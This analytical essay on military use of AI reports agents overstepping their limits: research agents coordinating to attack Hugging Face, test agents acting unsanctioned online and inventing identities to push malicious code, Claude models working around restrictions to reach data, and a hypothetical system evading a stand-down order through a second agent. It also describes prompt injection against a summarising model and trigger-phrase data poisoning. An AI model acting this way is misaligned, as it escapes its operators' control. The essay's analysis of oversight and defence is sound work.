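Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate argued at a conference in December that each agent should have its own identity, MeriTalk reported. If an agent logs in as the officer who started it, an investigator may be unable to tell which of them changed a record. John Sahlin of GDIT, a government contractor, wanted each agent's permissions to expire when it finishes a task. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio would have the network block every connection that nobody has expressly allowed, because he does not trust instructions to a model to restrain it. Under these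 rules, an agent that reorders tyres could see only the tyre stock, and only until it had placed the order. The three men work for companies that sell such services, but their advice closely follows the zero-trust approach that the Pentagon has already adopted.

An organisation would also have to prove that it can stop its agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff tell an agent to stop and then check that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Agents that work together should take the drill together. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026 that Vaughan cites, about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Those were research systems with reduced safeguards, so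 the incident is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same, but it does show that testing agents one at a time can miss what a group will do.

A dangerous system could pass a careless drill. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a hypothetical operator who withdraws an AI system's authority to redirect military shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but the system had delegated some of the work to a second agent, which keeps redirecting shipments. The article therefore calls for independent records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions, stored where the AI cannot alter them. Testers would time the whole response, from noticing the problem to confirming that everything has stopped, and report the slowest cases as well as the average. They would reassess the system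 after any new model, tool or permission.

How quickly staff must respond when an AI system misbehaves depends on what the system is used for. The same article describes a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. That would be fast enough for a system that orders tyres, but too slow for one that warns of missiles.

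Pillai's company is developing a switch that automatically quarantines an agent when it behaves abnormally. He accepts that mission-critical systems may need a person to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. An enemy who learned what triggers the switch could also use it to disable an army's agents just before an attack. Staff therefore need to practise essential work without the agents. A unit that can no longer do this work by hand will also be reluctant to turn the agents off.

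The Senate committee's bill sets similar conditions for autonomous weapons. It would require that operators be able to intervene, end an operation and take manual control, and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

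### When the advice is all the commander sees

Admitting AI for some functions and barring it from others depends on a difference between advising and deciding, and Lin describes a case in which that difference almost disappears. Software reads the satellites and radars, concludes that an attack is under way and gives the president a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person involved. A human still makes the decision, so this would probably satisfy the Senate committee's ban. But the president has nothing else to go on, and people tend to defer to computers even when they have other evidence. Someone has to be able to look beyond the sensor data, as in 1979, when a training tape loaded by mistake looked like a real attack.

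Shanahan worries about advice that comes from outside nuclear command. Suppose a language model condenses 500 intelligence reports about a rival's missile units into one page and leaves out the report that explains their movements as an annual exercise. An analyst uses the page in an assessment, and planners use the assessment to draw up options. By the time the president sees the options, nobody may remember that a model was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give the president a reason for caution but would not restore the missing information.

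A learning system's advice can remain advice, rather than becoming the decision, if commanders have another way to find out what is happening and enough time to use it. A peacetime planner can spend a week checking an option drafted by AI, but a president with ten minutes can check a warning only if a separate crew is already reading a separate radar. By this test, militaries could use learning systems for maintenance forecasts and peacetime planning, but could use them for attack warning only alongside people who judge the original readings for themselves.

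Whether to admit a function therefore depends on staffing as well as software. If an army installs a warning model beside its analysts and later moves the analysts to other work, the model gains much of the power to decide, even though nobody has changed its code. Gillibrand's bill comes closer to covering this case than the committee's launch ban does. Its text, on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, counts any use of AI relating to NC3 as "high-consequence", along with decision support in time-sensitive operations. But even a model that passed a strict review on installation would need another review whenever the army cut the number of people able to contradict its warnings.

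## Whether separation holds in practice

An army that puts a learning system on a closed network relies on the network's barrier to keep outsiders away from the system. Vaughan also relies on the barrier, because he wants to keep out both hackers and learning systems. How well the barrier works depends on its type. Attackers have got into networks with no cable to the outside world, and into water pumps whose owners had never changed the factory password.

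### Carried across by hand

In 2008 someone at a base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop. The malicious code copied itself onto a network run by Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, and spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. Officials kept the case secret until 2010, when William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, wrote about it in *Foreign Affairs*. Lynn considered it the most significant breach ever of US military computers, according to *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), a report for the Pentagon's press service. The Associated Press (2010) quotes his warning that data could have passed from those systems to servers under foreign control, but the public still does not know how much did.

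According to CHDS, a homeland security centre, Lynn told an audience in New York, "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated." He said that someone had used the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. The code crossed with the data. Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) calls the worm relatively unsophisticated, and Lynn said it was not the most capable threat.

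Lynn blamed the infection on a foreign intelligence agency, but an article published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported that insiders doubted this. If they were right, ordinary malware got into secret networks without anyone aiming it there, which is nearly as worrying. The clean-up took nearly 14 months. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in 2010.

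Stuxnet, the worm that Vaughan's critics bring up, did physical damage. Researchers found it in 2010, mostly on computers in Iran. The security company Symantec concluded that it was built to attack one particular industrial control system. Outside analysts later estimated that it had wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* notes that Symantec could only guess how the worm got in, and guessed that someone had carried it in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly. In 2012 the New York Times, citing officials, reported that the United States and Israel had made the worm together.

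Stuxnet carried its instructions with it, so it could break machines without a connection back to its makers. An air gap that keeps secrets from leaving therefore does not protect against harmful software that is already inside and can work without outside contact.

Small amounts of data can also leave a sealed room without a drive. In 1943 engineers from Bell Labs, listening from about 80 feet away, picked up stray signals from an army cipher centre and recovered about three quarters of its messages within hours. Researchers have since shown that malicious code can leak data from isolated computers by radio, sound, heat or light. Hindustan Times describes a radio method that sends at most 60 bytes a second. At that speed a two-page order would take about a minute to leak, but a language model of 100 gigabytes would take about 53 years. All these modern methods require someone to get the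 malicious code onto the isolated computer first.

### People who are allowed in

Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, head of the Indian Air Force, told a conference in November 2026 that India's defence networks are air-gapped and so out of reach of cyberattack. "So, insider threat is being generated," he said. He named no incident and said technical and institutional safeguards were already in place. His reasoning is still plausible, because an enemy who cannot reach a network remotely has more reason to recruit, trick or blackmail an insider.

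In the best-known American case, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence specialist with a clearance and a SIPRNet login, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks without any foreign recruiter. In late 2010 the military banned all removable media, including discs and memory cards, on computers connected to SIPRNet. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2011) gives the leak as the main reason. A ban on drives is hard to maintain when people need them for their work. Within about two years, the Pentagon had banned drives to keep out malware, relaxed the ban, and then imposed a wider one to prevent leaks.

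People can also defeat a barrier while trying to be helpful. Researchers at the University of Illinois left 297 flash drives around their campus, and people plugged in 48 per cent of them, the first in less than six minutes. Most hoped to find the owner. The figure would probably be lower on a military base, where soldiers are under orders, but the 2008 breach required only one person to plug in a drive.

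Owners do not always know what is connected to their network. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, someone attached a credit-card-sized computer without permission, and in April 2018 a hacker got in through it. The intruder went unnoticed for about ten months and took roughly 500 megabytes of data. The laboratory's network was not air-gapped, but an unapproved device with a radio link could connect an air-gapped network to the outside without appearing on the network diagram.

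### A drill on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a mass Soviet launch. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Duty officers checked with the satellite and radar crews, who saw nothing, and called off the alert within minutes, though fighters had already taken off. NORAD later built a separate test facility so that engineers no longer had to run simulations on the live warning computers.

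A barrier around the edge of the network would not have prevented the 1979 false alarm, because the simulation and the warning system both belonged to NORAD, which had not separated them. Learning systems make that separation more important, because an army has to test a warning model on simulated attacks and test it again after every update. A separate test site reduces the danger of another such false alarm, but it needs realistic data, some of it secret, so it has to be protected too.

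### Nothing in the way

Most of the attacks that made news in the summer of 2026 did not have to cross a gap. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water for a few hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reports that staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, while the water tower kept supplying water. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026).

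The state's technology agency told reporters that the count of 30 meant investigators had found malicious activity in a system, not that the town had lost its water (Fortune, 2026). Some effects elsewhere were more serious. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning of 30 July, covers utilities in at least seven states and lists flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, but said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The two accounts are consistent only if CISA defines "significant" narrowly.

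Paganini (2026) writes in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, connected straight to a mobile modem, with no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. An analyst at the security company Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer that attackers were targeting small utilities with default passwords, which he called "very low-hanging fruit". On 22 July, CISA had updated an alert about such attacks, so the utilities had some warning. But the security company Tenable points out in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) that small utilities rarely employ anyone to act on an alert. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a firm conclusion by the end of July.

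The FBI and EPA add that contractors may have set up similar networks for several customers, so an attacker who gets into one may be able to get into the rest. They also found that the damage depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Staff in Plymouth could, and the water supply there was unaffected.

The attack on Taiwan the same month is harder to use as evidence about barriers, because press accounts do not explain how the agencies had separated their networks. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the digital ministry found overseas hackers had combined conventional methods with AI agents against government bodies. The Financial Times, citing the Israeli company Dream, reported that the hackers took over at least 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear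 safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream itself says only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. Neither the ministry's statement nor Dream's claims suggest that anyone gained control of a reactor or a power station.

Dream says the campaign lasted four days, which gives defenders little time to notice an intruder moving between zones. The ministry also warned that agents can use backup and testing systems to reach other systems. An agency that isolates its main database but keeps last month's backup on the office network still leaves a copy of most of its data exposed.

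### Walls made of software

Hackers reportedly broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, even though the Air Force had built it on zero trust, a security approach that verifies every user and device. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, Reuters, 27 November 2026) cites anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intruders had reached the control plane, the software administrators use to manage the whole platform. Cloud One runs on servers from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. It supports a system that combines air defence radar data from across North America, and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites.

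The reports conflict on how serious the breach was. Republic World's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System but Critical Parts* cites another anonymous source, who called it a minor nuisance that affected no classified or mission-critical system. That source dated the intrusion to early 2026, while Reuters was told it was discovered in about the last month. If both are right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for most of a year. The Pentagon has not confirmed the breach.

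Reuters reports that the Air Force responded to the breach by blocking updates to applications on the platform, so staff could not apply fixes just as companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. John Kindervag, who devised zero trust, argued that when a system bearing that name fails, somebody got a policy wrong, though he was not speaking about Cloud One in particular (Bernstein, 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*). He may well be right, but by that reasoning no breach could ever count as evidence against the design. A commander needs to know how often organisations get the policies right, and the Air Force has more money and expertise for this than most.

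The AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 also faced barriers made of software or rules. Vaughan noted that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents got past a software setting. In the evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the barriers were even weaker. According to Eurasia Review, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to get the change approved, but the project's maintainer refused it. The institute said that the agent had not directly escaped the secure test environment, and it found no real-world harm.

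The agents in that evaluation took unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of runs, but the test was run with the safeguards removed, so the rate is little evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's report of 9 October is more relevant to ordinary use because several of its cases happened during regular work. For example, its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data they were not supposed to have. The company described the real-world impact as minimal, though it also decided what to disclose.

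None of these accounts describes an agent crossing a physical gap. A gap would have protected the software project and the website by keeping the agents from reaching them, but it would not have made the agents follow their instructions. An agent on an isolated secret network might, for example, have to finish a fuel plan when its permissions do not cover one of the depots. If it behaves like the models in Anthropic's report, it may look for another account that covers the depot. The gap would not stop it, because everything it can reach through that account is on the same isolated network. On a command network, that could include the systems the army most wants to protect.

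### What a perfect gap lets through

A network for collecting intelligence has to let in material the enemy has shaped, such as photographs of disguised trucks, broadcasts and captured papers. Cross-domain solutions can strip hidden code out of a file, but they have to leave its words and images intact because they are the reason for collecting it.

Unlike decoys, which also fool people, prompt injection works only on language models. They process an officer's question and the documents being searched as a single text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Suppose an enemy expects a model to summarise a captured radio log, and adds a line telling it to leave out the entries about a certain bridge. A human analyst who noticed the line would distrust the whole log. A model might follow it and give the officer an apparently complete summary without those entries. The scanner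 at the edge of the network would not have flagged the line, because it is ordinary prose.

Isolation does make this harder, because the enemy cannot question the model on the secret network or see what it wrote, and so cannot easily learn whether the trick worked. Isolation helps less when an army uses a commercial model, as the Pentagon does, because the enemy can rent the public version and practise on it. The military version may behave differently enough to spoil the attempt, but Eckersley warned that an attacker does not always need to inspect the exact model.

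The harm the planted line can do depends on what the model is allowed to do after reading it. A model that only writes summaries can mislead the people who read them, though they may catch the omission if someone still checks the original log. An agent that can also change supply routes could send trucks the wrong way before anyone checked. An army can prevent that by barring any agent that reads captured material from issuing instructions, but much of an agent's appeal is that it can do both.

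### Failures make news

A failure rate cannbe calculated from these cases without knowing how many such networks exist and what share of breaches becomes public. Suppose, with invented figures, that the public has learned of 5 breaches of air-gapped military networks in 20 years. If 1,000 such networks exist and every breach becomes public, the chance of a breach is 0.025 per cent per network per year. If only 100 exist and nine in ten breaches stay secret, the chance is 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher. Nobody outside government knows which figure is closer to the truth, and governments do not know about the breaches they have failed to detect.

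Secrecy hides both failures and successes. Lynn disclosed the 2008 infection while arguing for a new cyber strategy, and Manning's leak became public because WikiLeaks published the documents. A spy who copies files and keeps quiet may never appear in any list of breaches. Successes, such as a submarine whose computers nobody has broken into for 15 years, do not make the news.

The requirements of each attack are a better guide to whether separation works than the number of attacks. Getting into an air-gapped network has required a person to carry something across the gap, knowingly or not, and Stuxnet apparently also took the work of two governments. The water attackers needed an internet connection and owners who had left their systems unsecured, and they tried more than 100 systems in a month. Attackers prefer easy targets, so the water cases do not prove that isolated plants would have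 withstood an attack. Still, a physical gap stops every attacker who depends on a remote connection, as most do, and this is true however many breaches remain secret.

Software isolation gives weaker assurance than a physical gap, because a flaw or a wrong setting can let in someone on another continent. It is therefore a poor main barrier for a command network, but it is useful behind a physical gap, where it can limit what an insider or an agent reaches.

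There is very little evidence about how learning systems behave behind an air gap. The incidents of 2026 show that agents sometimes exceed their permissions when they can reach the internet, and Stuxnet shows that software can do damage with no connection to its makers. Neither shows how often a model on a closed command network would misbehave, and an army that had such an incident would probably classify it. So supporters of enclosed use have good reason to trust the air gap against remote hackers, but that doesn't show that the model itself is safe. To test the model, an army would have to run it on a copy of the network, plant the kind of documents an enemy might plant, give it tasks it cannot finish within its permissions, and see what it does.

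## Training, memory and the isolation of secret data

A test of that kind applies only to the version of the model the army tested. If the model later trains on secret reports, its behaviour may change, which can undo the approval. Its weights will also hold some of what the reports said, where the usual access rules no longer work.

### Where a secret can stay

A system built around a language model can store information in the model's weights. Engineers can also leave those weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small separate file of extra numbers used alongside the model. Many systems have a searchable document store, and software copies relevant passages from it into the prompt each time someone asks a question. A system may also save past conversations or instructions from its users.

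| Place | Can it follow each user's permissions? | How to remove a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, because every user of the model uses the same weights | Retrain the model without it |
| Add-on | Only as a whole, for people cleared for everything in it | Delete the add-on and train a new one |
| Document store | Yes, document by document | Delete the document and any stored copies |
| Conversation memory | Yes, if each entry keeps the restrictions of its sources | Delete the entry |

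An AI system can keep changing with use even when its weights are frozen. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an offline assistant with fixed weights for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force. When an analyst gives an answer a thumbs-down and adds a comment, the system turns the comment into a rule and includes it in later prompts, with up to 15 rules at a time. During testing, a reviewer asked for numbered lists, and the model was using them within two exchanges. A comment telling the model to ignore a certain type of antenna would become a rule in the same way, and an army that checked only the weights would miss the change.

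### Why weights cannot check a clearance

Agencies divide their most sensitive secrets into compartments, each open to only some of the people with a top secret clearance. Suppose an agency trains a model on two compartments, one covering submarine patrols and the other an informant in a foreign navy. An officer cleared only for the submarine compartment asks why a patrol changed course, and the model answers that an informant had warned of an exercise. The informant is now in more danger, even though the officer did nothing wrong and the network may have no outside connection.

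In a database, an informant's report would be a separate record with its own permissions. Training a language model spreads the effect of each report across many of the same numbers that store everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate record to lock. *DOMBA* (2024) describes language models as inherently lacking the access controls that organisations put on their files.

Models can also repeat training text word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early language model, that they suspected were memorised. They found that 604 reproduced training data, some of it from a single document. They had picked the most suspicious outputs, so this is not a leak rate, but it shows that a secret can be at risk even if it appears rarely. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) cites the same work for the finding that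 larger models leak more.

An agency could tell the model who is asking and train it to refuse questions whose answers that person isn't allowed to see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test using made-up organisations in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted. Newer methods do better. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trained models to work out whether a user had permission before answering. The models refused more unauthorised requests without losing much accuracy, and resisted three kinds of attack, including automated attacks that were repeatedly revised. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's internal signals according to the user's permissions, with no extra training.

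These methods are worth having as a second barrier, but the secret is still in the weights, and nobody can test every question that might reveal it. A company might accept that risk for its sales figures, whereas an agency could lose an informant through one successful question.

### Five compartments, 31 models

The surest protection is to give each person a model that has trained only on what that person may see. With five compartments, each one is either inside or outside a person's access. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, or 31 without the empty one. For *n* compartments the number is

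2ⁿ − 1

so ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations and twenty allow more than a million.

Updating the models would be harder than building them. Each of the five compartments belongs to 16 of the 31 combinations, so correcting one report would require retraining 16 models. In practice, an agency needs models only for the combinations that somebody holds, perhaps a dozen, but transferring one employee between offices could require another model. Alabdulkareem and colleagues reject this design as impractical.

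Five models, one for each compartment, would be cheap enough, but none could answer a question that needed data from two compartments. An analyst cleared for both the submarine and informant compartments would have to ask each model separately and combine the answers by hand.

### Keeping the secrets outside the model

A frozen model that has never been trained on secrets can serve all 31 combinations if the document store checks permissions. The Brazilian assistant already has most of the parts this requires. It splits manuals into passages of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), finds the 20 closest to the question, ranks them again more carefully and gives the model no more than five. It records the document and page beside each passage. A network with compartments could also record who may read each passage and search only those the user is permitted to read. The model would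 then never receive the informant's report when the submarine officer asks a question, and the report could be removed later by deleting a file.

Dantas and colleagues store search results for an hour to save time, which is sensible when everyone may read the same manual. If officers with different permissions shared that store, one could receive passages found for another that they aren't allowed to read. A shared conversation memory has the same problem.

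Document permissions also don't cover what a model can work out by combining documents. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines a system with access to maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment readiness and deployments. A user asks which units will have trouble over the next 60 days, and the answer reveals weaknesses that no single document contained. Lee sells security products, but the problem is real. A human analyst with the same files could cause it too, but a model makes it easier because the user doesn't have to know which files to combine.

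Alabdulkareem and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model may not understand a secret field well enough to search it. If an agency has invented a new kind of sensor, a model trained only on public text may not recognise which reports are about it. A good glossary in the document store would help the model recognise new names, but would probably be less help in understanding new physics.

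### One add-on for each compartment

The paper's own solution is to train a separate add-on for each compartment and load only the ones a user is cleared to see. An officer cleared for compartments A and B gets a model without the add-on for C, so no wording of a question can extract C's contents. This guarantee assumes that the underlying model contains no secrets and that the ordinary permission system works.

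The difficulty is getting the add-ons to work together. The researchers, one of them from the US Space Force, made three databases and trained an add-on for each. The model had to turn questions in English into database queries, some of which needed two or three databases at once. They scored each query by the number of edits needed to correct it, relative to its length, so 0 is perfect. Their best method averaged 0.21. A single, insecure model trained on all three databases averaged 0.35, though it did slightly better than the add-ons when ChatGPT had reworded the questions.

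The combined questions were harder than those averages show. The insecure model got nearly every question about a single database exactly right, but no more than 1.7 per cent of those that drew on more than one. The researchers published exact scores only for the insecure models, so it is hard to say how often an officer could use the add-ons' answers without correcting them. They used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and said that practical use would need a much stronger one.

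*AdapterSwap* (2024) tested secrecy with public web pages, treating each website as a category. The Mistral model's perplexity on the restricted text was 28.2 without the right add-on and 1.9 with it, the latter roughly equivalent to choosing between two equally likely next words. The add-on clearly held the information. A perplexity as low as 1.9 suggests that the add-on had memorised much of the text, so an army would have to guard its file as closely as the original reports.

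Storage is a minor problem. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), two add-ons and a gate that checks a user's key enlarge the model by at most 1.34 per cent. Users without the key get an add-on designed to protect personal data, which makes the data much harder, but not impossible, to extract. *Permit* (2026) warns that the overhead of keeping separate modules becomes substantial as roles, levels and subjects multiply. Five compartments would be manageable, but an agency with hundreds might spend more time maintaining add-ons than it saved by using them.

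*DOMBA* combines two models trained on different restricted data. Its formula keeps a word's probability close to the lower of the two models' estimates, so the combined model can still use general knowledge that both share but rarely produces a name that only one has learned. This also hides the name from people entitled to see it, so the method suits a writing assistant better than an intelligence search.

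### The plan to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, earlier contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. The new training could put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

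Training a model on secret data might improve its answers about events that never became public. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives the example of a situation that resembles a past one known only from secret records. A document store could supply those records too, but a trained model might detect a pattern across thousands of them that a search returning five passages would miss.

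According to The Decoder, the official said training would take place in data centres accredited for secret work, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely, and only with a clearance. Before training began, the Pentagon would test how well models did with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite pictures.

These measures would help considerably to keep secrets from the companies and their other customers. They do not address the case of the submarine officer, who has a clearance and works inside the accredited network. Fortune reported in April that defence and intelligence agencies were still trying to use AI while maintaining secrecy. The Pentagon could restrict each trained model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but fewer people would qualify as more data was added.

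Since March, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that such training has begun. In September Vincent reported that staff on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform were using commercial models tuned for government, but this doesn't show that anyone had tuned them on secret data.

Suppliers are preparing to train models on secret data, though. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes Missionforce Foundry, a product announced in December that can train models inside classified and air-gapped networks. Salesforce says that customers keep their own weights and that built-in permissions control who can see each piece of information. It also promises to trace data from its source through the model to the application. This would be much harder for a report that training had mixed into the weights a year earlier than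 for a document the model had just read.

### Planted documents and failed deletions

If an agency trains a model on captured documents, an enemy can plant documents among them to corrupt the model, an attack called data poisoning. In an experiment published in October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

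If this holds for military training, adding millions of genuine reports won't dilute the poison. An enemy could leave 250 files on laptops it expected to lose. But the experiment tested a crude effect, producing gibberish, and did not establish that 250 files would be enough for much larger models or subtler behaviour, such as ignoring one type of launcher. The agency might also filter out the files before training. If it missed them, the damage would be hard to find by testing, because the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears.

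A planted file in a document store can mislead the model too, but only when a search retrieves it, and a suspicious analyst can delete it. Once a model has trained on the file, removing its influence from the weights is much harder. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested methods meant to make a model "unlearn" facts. They retrained the models on some of the removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before the unlearning, so most of the information was still in the weights.

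The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models still kept about 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget after unlearning designed to preserve their usefulness. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in 4 bits, the figure rose to 83 per cent. This matters for isolated networks because, as Dantas and colleagues note, organisations often compress models to run them on local machines. A model could pass a deletion test at headquarters, then reveal the deleted name once it is compressed to run on a ship's smaller computer.

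The reliable remedy is to retrain from a clean copy without the document. That could be very expensive for a large model, but training one of Alabdulkareem and colleagues' add-ons took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. This is a strong reason for an agency that insists on training on secret data to keep that training in small, separate files.

### A learning system that draws the boundary

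All these designs assume that somebody has labelled each document correctly. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot in which AI would help label documents. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. A small deployment is due within 180 days, or by early April 2027. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force secretary will run the pilot, supervised by the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence.

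If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. Until now, specially designated officials have made these decisions, which are the first rulings that a piece of information needs protection. A reference could simply record the officials' rulings, but Feinberg's memo also calls for an "automated security classification capability", which suggests that the system would do more than record them. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop, which published Lawrence's report, what models the system would use.

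There are good reasons to want help with this work. An Air Force notice in August said that hundreds of officials do it with outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much. The department also has about 140 million paper pages still to clear. At one minute per page, that would take one person roughly 1,170 years of full-time work. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes and help allies get information they need, since much of it is not especially sensitive.

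He also warned that a system could mislabel information faster than people do, and that the mistake might go unnoticed until the information reached an ally with weaker security. An enemy could piece together a secret from several harmless-looking releases, much as Lee's imagined model does with supply records. To take an invented error rate, if ACME gave too low a label to half a per cent of the paper backlog, it would mislabel 700,000 pages.

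Such an error would be worse than an ordinary wrong answer, because the other barriers depend on the label. A cross-domain solution checks the markings on a file, and a document store with access controls uses them to determine who may search it. If ACME marks the informant's report as routine, both can work correctly and still give it to the wrong person. In that sense, a learning system would control part of the boundary meant to contain learning systems. For example, an army that banned models from every command post could still depend on one to determine what reached the command posts' networks.

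The safest arrangement would let ACME recommend a higher classification level on its own but require a named official to approve a lower one, since a mistaken downgrade could expose a secret. But over-classification is one of Feinberg's main complaints, and correcting it means lowering labels, so the official would have to review the same pages that the department wants to clear quickly. Some risk may be acceptable for forty-year-old travel records but not for the names of informants.

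### When a frozen model goes stale

A frozen model with a controlled document store is the most secure of these designs for most compartmented work, but it falls behind newer models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that the leading AI company changes every month, "maybe every week". Security approval takes much longer. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected an early July launch. ChatGPT arrived about eight weeks late, even though the platform is connected and unclassified. On an isolated network, someone also has to physically carry in the new version.

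How much this matters depends on whether facts or skills have gone out of date. New facts can go into the document store without changing the model. When someone uploads a revised manual, the Brazilian assistant discards its saved search results, so an analyst who asks about a radar gets the new frequency straight away. Skills are harder to update. If an enemy changes the shape of its decoys, a frozen image classifier can't learn to tell them from real launchers from a new manual and has to be retrained on new examples.

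A system that learned from analysts' corrections each night could adapt much sooner. It could also learn from a tired analyst's errors or an enemy's decoys before anyone tested the change. If it trained on records that its own labels had helped produce, as some police forecasting systems do with patrol data, it could reinforce its earlier mistakes.

An army can get some of that speed without changing the weights. The Brazilian feedback rules would be much safer if a second person had to approve each rule and each rule expired when the next tested version arrived. For an image classifier, which takes no written instructions, a unit could put a warning about the new decoys on every analyst's screen within a day. The warning would help with decoys that the model marks as launchers but not with real launchers that it misses, so analysts would have to search the pictures themselves until the replacement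 arrives.

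## What military command gains from these systems and what they get wrong

Under a permanent ban on learning systems, analysts would have to search every picture themselves. Military command would lose whatever speed or quality the software adds to their work. Most published figures measure speed, and few come with an error rate.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find possible targets, narrow them down to the lawful ones, assign them to firing units and eventually fire live rounds at practice targets.

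Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Her comparison covers efficiency but gives no error rate. It also compares an exercise, in which a wrong target harms no one, with a war. Computers and satellites improved a great deal in the 20 years between the two, so Maven can't account for the whole difference.

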